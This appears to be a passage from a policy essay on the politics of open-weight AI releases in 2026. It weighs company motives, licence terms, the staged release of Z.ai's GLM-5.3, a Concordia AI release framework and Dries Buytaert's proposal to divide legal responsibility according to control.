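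Cloud companies gain from open weights because someone who downloads a free model still has to run it somewhere. Amazon has interests on both sides. It rents out computers and signed the July letter, but it is also Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Hugging Face makes its money from a platform where people share models.

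Start-up investors benefit when their companies can build on cheap models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was an early signatory of the letter. Sacks also comes from venture capital. Gizmodo reports that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, say they have sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency investments, but that questions about his position have continued.

Releasing open weights gains Chinese developers customers who might not trust a service hosted in China but are happy to run a Chinese model on their own hardware. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and wants to raise its annual cloud and AI revenue fivefold to $100 billion within five years. Artzi thinks the Chinese government probably supports open-model companies as part of its industrial policy, though he admits that outsiders can only guess how much these companies depend on the state. He adds that if they also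 distil American models, they are partly relying on training that the closed labs paid for.

Mozilla published the figures that Krikorian uses, and it has its own AI company, Mozilla.ai. This is a good reason to trace the figures to their source, although it does not make them wrong.

These interests don't refute the case for open weights. Researchers can study a downloaded model more closely than a hosted one, even if Nvidia profits from selling them the chips. The signatories' less certain claims, such as that openness improves security overall, need the same independent checking as the hosted labs' warnings.

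### Meta's changes of course

Meta's position on open weights has moved several times, usually in step with its plans. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to AI models, so giving Llama away did not reduce its revenue. In July 2025, while building a new Superintelligence Labs division to catch up with the leaders, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. He gave safety as the reason. Asked on an earnings call whether his thinking had changed, he said that it had not particularly, because Meta had never published everything, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*

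The division's first public model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a proprietary product. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, which had recently had a middling reception. By July people were paying for access to Muse Spark, which gave Meta the same reason as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep its best model private.

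In August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that Washington should make it easier for American open models to compete. He also asked the government to work closely with the labs instead of imposing "a rigid process and review timeline". *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over those two companies, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*.

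On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. "We want everyone to have access to the best models," the company wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But it had just launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, who represents Meta on AI, said the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

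*Open Sourcing GPTs*, published in January 2025 before any of these reversals, presents an economic model that predicts much of this behaviour without reference to safety. In that model, an open AI model can improve through other people's investment as well as the developer's own, while a closed one can earn more from sales. The developer does better by keeping its AI model closed if the quality is above a certain level, and by opening it if the quality is below that level. A closed model is also worth less when a competitor's model improves, so a company that falls behind has more reason to open its own.

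OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss two days before releasing the stronger GPT-5 as a hosted model.

A cautious company would behave in almost the same way. The strongest model is usually both the most valuable and the most dangerous, so publishing weaker models and withholding the best one fits either motive. Outsiders could learn more from a case where the two motives conflict. The reason would probably be commercial if a company withheld a valuable model that outside testers had found harmless, and safety if it withheld a dangerous model that it had no plans to sell. Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders can't tell which motive matters more there.

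### What the hosted labs did in 2026

OpenAI and Google signed the July letter even though both depend on selling access to closed models. The letter did not commit them to publish anything, and signing it pleased developers and critics of regulation in the White House. Meanwhile, according to Axios, OpenAI was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what either company would accept if it meant losing money.

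Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter is consistent with both commercial and safety motives. The company sells hosted models, and it also disagreed with two of the letter's safety claims. Refusing had a downside for Anthropic, because it left the company "alone in defending the business model all three companies still depend on", as Axios put it, shortly before an expected public offering. A company concerned only with its image would probably have signed.

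Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese open-weight models is better evidence that Anthropic is not simply protecting its sales. He acknowledged in Anthropic's statement that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". The Trump administration was considering action against open models at the time, so his support might have influenced its decision. This evidence is limited because Amodei was answering public accusations and a ban would have angered many of his customers.

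He did support two other measures that would hurt his Chinese competitors. He wanted the government to stop sales of powerful chips to China and to act against large-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, a successful crackdown on distillation would give Anthropic more time without a comparable open-weight competitor. His main stated reason was fear that authoritarian governments would take the military lead, rather than concern about open weights.

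The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks governments can realistically enforce controls on computing power but not on software. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), however, it questions how Anthropic justifies the two measures. It says an AI industry accused of training on pirated books should explain why it objects when others copy its models' answers. It also points out that Anthropic sells to the American government and defence sector, so the company is objecting to the wrong state having the capability. The firm says that may be sound foreign policy, but it "is not a safety argument". Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict even models whose developers had never distilled anything.

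OpenAI and Anthropic backed different safety bills in Massachusetts. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the results. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules for civil penalties. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

The bills don't settle the argument about motives. Anthropic and OpenAI sell much the same product in much the same way, so their business model cannot fully explain which rules they support. But a critic could still say that Anthropic wanted expensive rules because it could afford them, and that OpenAI wanted cheaper ones.

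Amodei himself replied in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, including itself, while helping smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn largely sides with Amodei and compares AI rules with food safety regulations. Big restaurant chains probably find those regulations easier to follow, he writes, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison suggests that regulation in general can leave plenty of competition, but training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. If a rule drove out two of only ten frontier developers, customers would have noticeably less choice.

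### Rules that do not depend on trust

Lawmakers can't know executives' motives, but they can write rules that would work reasonably well even if every company acted selfishly. Outside testing is the most useful of these. If a public body such as the UK's AISI chooses the tests and runs them on both open and hosted models, a lab's exaggerations matter much less. Amodei wants mandatory testing, and AI Frontiers, which opposes most restrictions on open models, would accept outside evaluation before release if necessary.

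Testing can become a barrier if officials apply it unevenly. If the best open-weight model trails the best hosted one by four months, a 30-day test for every frontier model would leave the gap unchanged, while a test only for open models would widen it to five months. Sacks's concern about queues is also reasonable, and a fixed deadline would help. If the testers had not reported by then, the developer could release the model unless officials gave a written reason for more time.

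Size thresholds spare start-ups and universities fixed costs. Mishcon de Reya supports exempting smaller developers but thinks the labs should not set the thresholds alone. A lab might prefer a threshold just low enough to catch its next competitor. AI Frontiers warns of a "regulatory cliff", where the developer of an open model suddenly faces heavy and uncertain liability once the model crosses the threshold. Lawmakers could soften this by adding duties gradually and saying exactly what a developer must do to comply.

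Thresholds that exempt small developers only partly answer the complaint, because the open-weight developers that compete most directly with Anthropic and OpenAI are large. Meta and Alibaba can afford any likely test, but they cannot comply with a rule that requires them to switch off every copy of a published model. A fairer rule would cap the risk and let developers choose how to stay below the cap, for example by removing dangerous knowledge before publication. There may be models for which no method works, and the rule would prevent their open release. That would still favour labs that only offer hosted models, but the reason would be a measured danger that outsiders could examine.

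Companies on both sides should therefore publish the evidence behind their claims. A lab that calls a competitor's model dangerous could release its test methods and scores, and give the most sensitive details to independent testers in confidence. A developer that calls its open-weight model safe could do the same and include results from versions with the safeguards removed, as Meta could for Muse Wonder.

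## Whether the conflict is about openness or about authority

People read the conflict over model releases as being about either openness or authority. In the first reading, the parties disagree about whether anyone should be able to download a model's weights. In the second, they disagree about who may set the terms of a release, and openness matters because no one can control a model after its weights are published. Independent tests can show how dangerous a model is, but they can't determine who should act on the result.

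A clear rule about which weights developers may publish would end most of the conflict if it is about openness, but if it is about authority, people would keep fighting over who wrote the rule and who applied it.

### Sorting the cases

The two readings are easier to compare if we sort known cases by the form of release and by who made the decision:

| | Developer decided | Government decided or pressed for it |
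|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners it had chosen for Project Glasswing. | Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a Commerce Department directive. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. |
| Open weights | Moonshot published Kimi K3. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after a delay. | No clear case so far |

The last cell is empty partly because of how the grid sorts models. When a government stops a developer from publishing a model's weights, the model stays on the developer's servers or goes unreleased, so it doesn't belong in the open-weight row. A model would belong in the last cell only if a government had ordered or licensed someone to publish its weights.

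If the conflict is about openness, people's opinion of a release should change with its form even when the same party decides, whereas a conflict about authority should make their opinion change with the decision-maker even when the form stays the same. There is a reasonable example of each pattern.

OpenAI chose to restrict its most permissive hacking models to approved customers. When the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, it complied but objected to making the arrangement permanent. Both restrictions applied to hosted models, and the main difference was who wanted them. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.6 is a general-purpose model, and restricting it probably cost OpenAI more sales.

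The dispute over GLM-5.3, by contrast, was about openness. When Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned about the model, Z.ai's customers could already use it on the company's servers, and he was worried about the coming publication of the weights. Z.ai made the release decisions in both cases, so his objection was to the form of the release.

Some customers want open weights mainly to escape other people's authority. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 shortly after Anthropic suspended its two models in June. The South China Morning Post described the launch as part of an effort by Chinese companies to win over users put off Western models by high prices and geopolitical manoeuvring. A customer who has just lost access to Fable may want a model that nobody can switch off without having any opinion about openness in general.

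### The release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the hardest case to classify because Z.ai spent two weeks acting like a lab that offers only hosted access, then gave up most of its control over the model.

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and reported strong hacking scores. According to the company's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, it had added exercises in finding security flaws to the model's training and expected the model to improve at this. The company was surprised when the model also began to plan multi-stage attacks. Z.ai wrote that the model's ability to carry out attacks was "growing fastest exactly where we are furthest behind".

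Z.ai therefore withheld the weights and gave different groups different access. Selected security partners could test the model in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that only these vetted partners got the most sensitive features for developing attacks, and that Z.ai added safeguards so the model would refuse malicious requests from everyone else. SiliconANGLE reported at launch that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service, which cost between $18 and $168 a month, could already use the model. The arrangement closely resembled OpenAI's Daybreak, with a restricted tier for approved defenders and a filtered model for paying customers.

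Like Anthropic, Z.ai used its models to find flaws in other people's software before attackers could. Working with several Chinese security teams since GLM-5.2, it had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, the oldest dating back roughly 40 years. Experts rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity. The company wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." It set up a public ledger to track the flaws as it disclosed them, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

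Two weeks was a short time to patch so much software. A model that has found a flaw once can probably find it again, so anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could use it to search for unpatched flaws. The partners in Project Glasswing had about five months before a comparable open-weight model arrived, and even they struggled to install patches quickly enough.

Before the testing was finished, Z.ai also announced how long it would delay the release. That gave defenders a date to prepare for, but it suggests that the company expected to publish regardless of the results. It could presumably have postponed the release again if the results had been alarming.

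Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so he was not fully independent.

Accounts differ on when the delay ended. Z.ai's repository record on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, has a creation date of 25 August. The Italian company noze, in its article *GLM-5.3*, takes that as the publication date and says the weights arrived three days early. The German site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.3*, gives 28 August. Z.ai may have created the repository on 25 August and kept it private until 28 August.

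Anyone could then download the files without asking permission. By 2 September people had downloaded them 94,403 times, by noze's count, and compressed versions from another group, Unsloth, 74,544 times. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

### What the GLM-5.3 licence requires

Z.ai kept one power over some users of GLM-5.3, because the custom licence listed in its repository requires some large hosts to get approval. Early reports had suggested there would be no conditions. SiliconANGLE wrote before publication that Z.ai planned to use an open-source licence. GLM-5.2 had come with the permissive MIT licence, which Z.ai advertised as having "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis.

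*Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reproduces the clause, which applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in any consecutive twelve months. Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses the model, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose. Z.ai determines the scope and method of the review but must do so reasonably.

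Everyone else can use GLM-5.3 almost as freely as under the MIT licence. According to noze, a "Model as a Service" business lets third parties run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes companies that only build the model into a product for end users and those that pass requests on to another host. A start-up can therefore host GLM-5.3 for paying customers without a review, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google would presumably need one.

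The clause gives Z.ai a little of the authority held by a lab that only hosts its model, but over the companies least likely to misuse the model. A criminal with a downloaded copy will ignore the licence. A small host with poor security doesn't need approval, which makes it doubtful that security is the clause's only purpose. The largest cloud companies are also the ones that could most easily undercut Z.ai's own service. But they could reach far more users than a small host, so reviewing their safeguards might do some good.

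Other Chinese developers besides Z.ai have also tightened their terms. Brand and Lambert report that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires commercial agreements with companies that sell access to the model or fine-tune it for others. MiniMax requires agreements above a revenue threshold for its M3 model and prohibits some uses. By contrast, Google and Meta have moved their open models to the standard Apache 2.0 licence. If the conflict is about openness, all these models belong in the same category because their weights are public, but their developers claim different amounts of control over how others use them after release.

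### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework in which Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional," ask for stricter standards before publication, and set out how a developer should decide.

Developers should weigh where and how people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do against how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. Publishing the weights increases the risk from the first two, because it makes the model available to ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-funded attackers at once, with nobody overseeing how they run it.

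The developer then puts the model into one of three zones:

| Zone | Developer's judgement of the risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model to do harm | Publishes the weights in full |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra precautions | Releases in stages, restricts access to approved users, or offers a hosted service while it considers publication |
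| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

Tse and colleagues also want developers to track the total risk from successive releases. They can only suggest that platforms, hosts and defenders try to limit the damage if a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone.

By these standards, Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as yellow for two weeks and then as green. The framework did not yet exist in August, but Tse and colleagues offer the release as a good example of staging. They say that Z.ai finished its safety evaluations before full publication, but they don't say what it found, so it is unclear what changed in those two weeks. Better refusals alone would not have justified the change, since fine-tuning can remove them. Full publication would make sense if the tests were reassuring or if partners had repaired enough software.

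The framework leaves much to the developer. Its thresholds are not numerical and depend on a "holistic judgment". Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the added risk of publishing a model against the added benefit, and expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. They recommend outside audits for open-weight models that surpass the best hosted ones, but do not give the auditors a veto.

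In August Z.ai had the same authority as Anthropic or OpenAI to choose partners, set terms and delay a release. The framework would make developers use that authority more cautiously before publishing weights, but would not transfer any of it to the public or a government. This partly supports the view that the conflict is about authority, although the difference between Z.ai and a lab that hosts its models, small at first, became large once Z.ai published the weights.

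### Responsibility at each point of control

*Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) argues that if publishing a model divides control among many people, the law could divide responsibility in the same way. Its author, Dries Buytaert, founded Drupal, a widely used open-source program for building websites, and describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights.

Buytaert points out that open weights "unbundle" the roles that a hosted provider usually combines. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to publish. A platform such as Hugging Face controls how it checks uploaded files and what it tells people about where the files came from. A company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. Buytaert would give each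 of them legal duties that match what they control.

Buytaert compares this with the rules on drinking and driving. Manufacturers must certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need a licence and must stay below an alcohol limit, and bars can lose their licence. No single rule prevents every accident, but each applies to someone who can reduce the danger. Buytaert once wanted a software regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He changed his mind because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, while a general-purpose model has too many uses to approve one by one.

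European rules already partly follow this logic. Tse and colleagues note that under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But they consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

Buytaert's approach works best for accidents and careless products. If a company lets an AI agent delete its customers' records without asking anyone, the company could easily have prevented the harm, so it makes sense to hold it responsible. The approach is much weaker against a deliberate attacker who runs a downloaded model. The attacker is both the product builder and the user, so nobody else sets the permissions or keeps the logs. Punishing the attacker afterwards also requires finding them, possibly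 in a country that will not cooperate.

Buytaert accepts that publication could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control over a catastrophically dangerous model. He would therefore let a government block a release, open or hosted, but only if it has clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
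2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of moving access to another country or another channel?

He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, not ordinary fraud or abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met this standard, but he thought one eventually would.

### Applying the test to GLM-5.3

Suppose a government had asked Buytaert's two questions about GLM-5.3 just before Z.ai published the weights.

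GLM-5.3 would have made some attacks easier. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of browser attacks, compared with 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, a leading model that people could already download. Two hosted models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored above 76 per cent, but an attacker would have had to get past their safeguards. GLM-5.3 was therefore a large advance for attackers who relied on downloaded weights, and a smaller advance, or none, for those who could misuse the best hosted models.

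That is not clear evidence of catastrophic harm. A browser attack can be a step towards shutting down a hospital or a power grid, but the attacker also has to get through the rest of the network and avoid detection. Independent tests found GLM-5.3 unreliable at multi-stage attacks. On the public evidence, the answer to the first question was no, and a government applying Buytaert's test would have let Z.ai publish.

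The answer to the second question depends on which government is asking. The United States had no power to stop a Chinese company from uploading a file. China could have stopped Z.ai, but blocking GLM-5.3 alone would have gained two or three months, because Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Blocking both models could have gained more time. When a government asks the question about a single release, the answer will often be no, because another company is about to publish something similar. A government would do better to ask it about a rule that covers all the companies it has authority over.

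Buytaert's test also has a practical weakness. He makes developers responsible for testing their models, but puts the burden of proof on a government that wants to block one. In August, the evidence about GLM-5.3 came largely from Z.ai and the partners it had selected. A government trying to block the model would have had to rely mostly on that evidence, unless the law had given officials the right to test the model before publication.

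The test is fairly clear about who has authority. The developer decides by default, and the government can overrule the developer in exceptional cases. But nobody can apply the test without first estimating the danger.

### How much the authority reading explains

Treating the conflict as one about authority explains some alliances that are puzzling if it is only about openness. OpenAI and Google could sign the July letter alongside Meta and Mozilla while keeping their best models closed, because the letter defended a developer's freedom to choose. Anthropic hosts its models, like OpenAI, but it refused to sign and wants the government to be able to block risky training.

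The authority reading also explains why some people object to gatekeeping by both companies and governments. David Sacks opposes Anthropic's influence over safety rules and also opposes a regulator that would have to approve models. Andy Konwinski said Anthropic had no right to impose hidden limits on Fable 5, and he would have the same reason to object if officials had imposed them.

Some of this evidence also fits the view that the conflict is about openness, because developers and governments have mostly restricted hosted models, which supporters of open weights dislike anyway. The dispute over GPT-5.6 is better evidence that the conflict is about authority, since OpenAI doesn't generally object to hosting models or restricting access to them.

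But the authority reading leaves out a disagreement about danger. Brockman expected open models like GLM-5.3 to make attackers considerably more dangerous. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's poor results at hacking. Those results are rather weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. Still, the two sides predict different things about what attackers will do with published weights, and neither prediction depends on who has the right to publish them.

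Even if everyone agreed that a single public agency should decide, officials applying the same law could still disagree about whether to publish a model. In the earlier worked example, publishing adds 115 units of expected harm if the chance of a hidden danger is 5 per cent, and 23 units if it is 1 per cent. If openness brings 3 units of benefit a month, it is worth 72 units over the two years. An official who believes the chance is 5 per cent would withhold the weights, while a colleague who believes it is 1 per cent would publish them. Their disagreement would be much the same as the one between Brockman and his critics.

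Agreeing on how dangerous the models are would not settle who should decide on their release either. A developer might still weigh its own lost sales, and a national government might ignore harm to people abroad. Konwinski would still object to a few companies controlling the best models, even if those models were perfectly safe.

Disagreements about authority and about danger matter to different degrees in different cases. The conflict over Fable's hidden limits was mainly about authority, because many critics thought that Anthropic had no right to decide who could do AI research. Danger mattered more with GLM-5.3. Few people would care whether Z.ai had the right to publish the weights if they were sure that the model could not help anyone carry out a serious attack.
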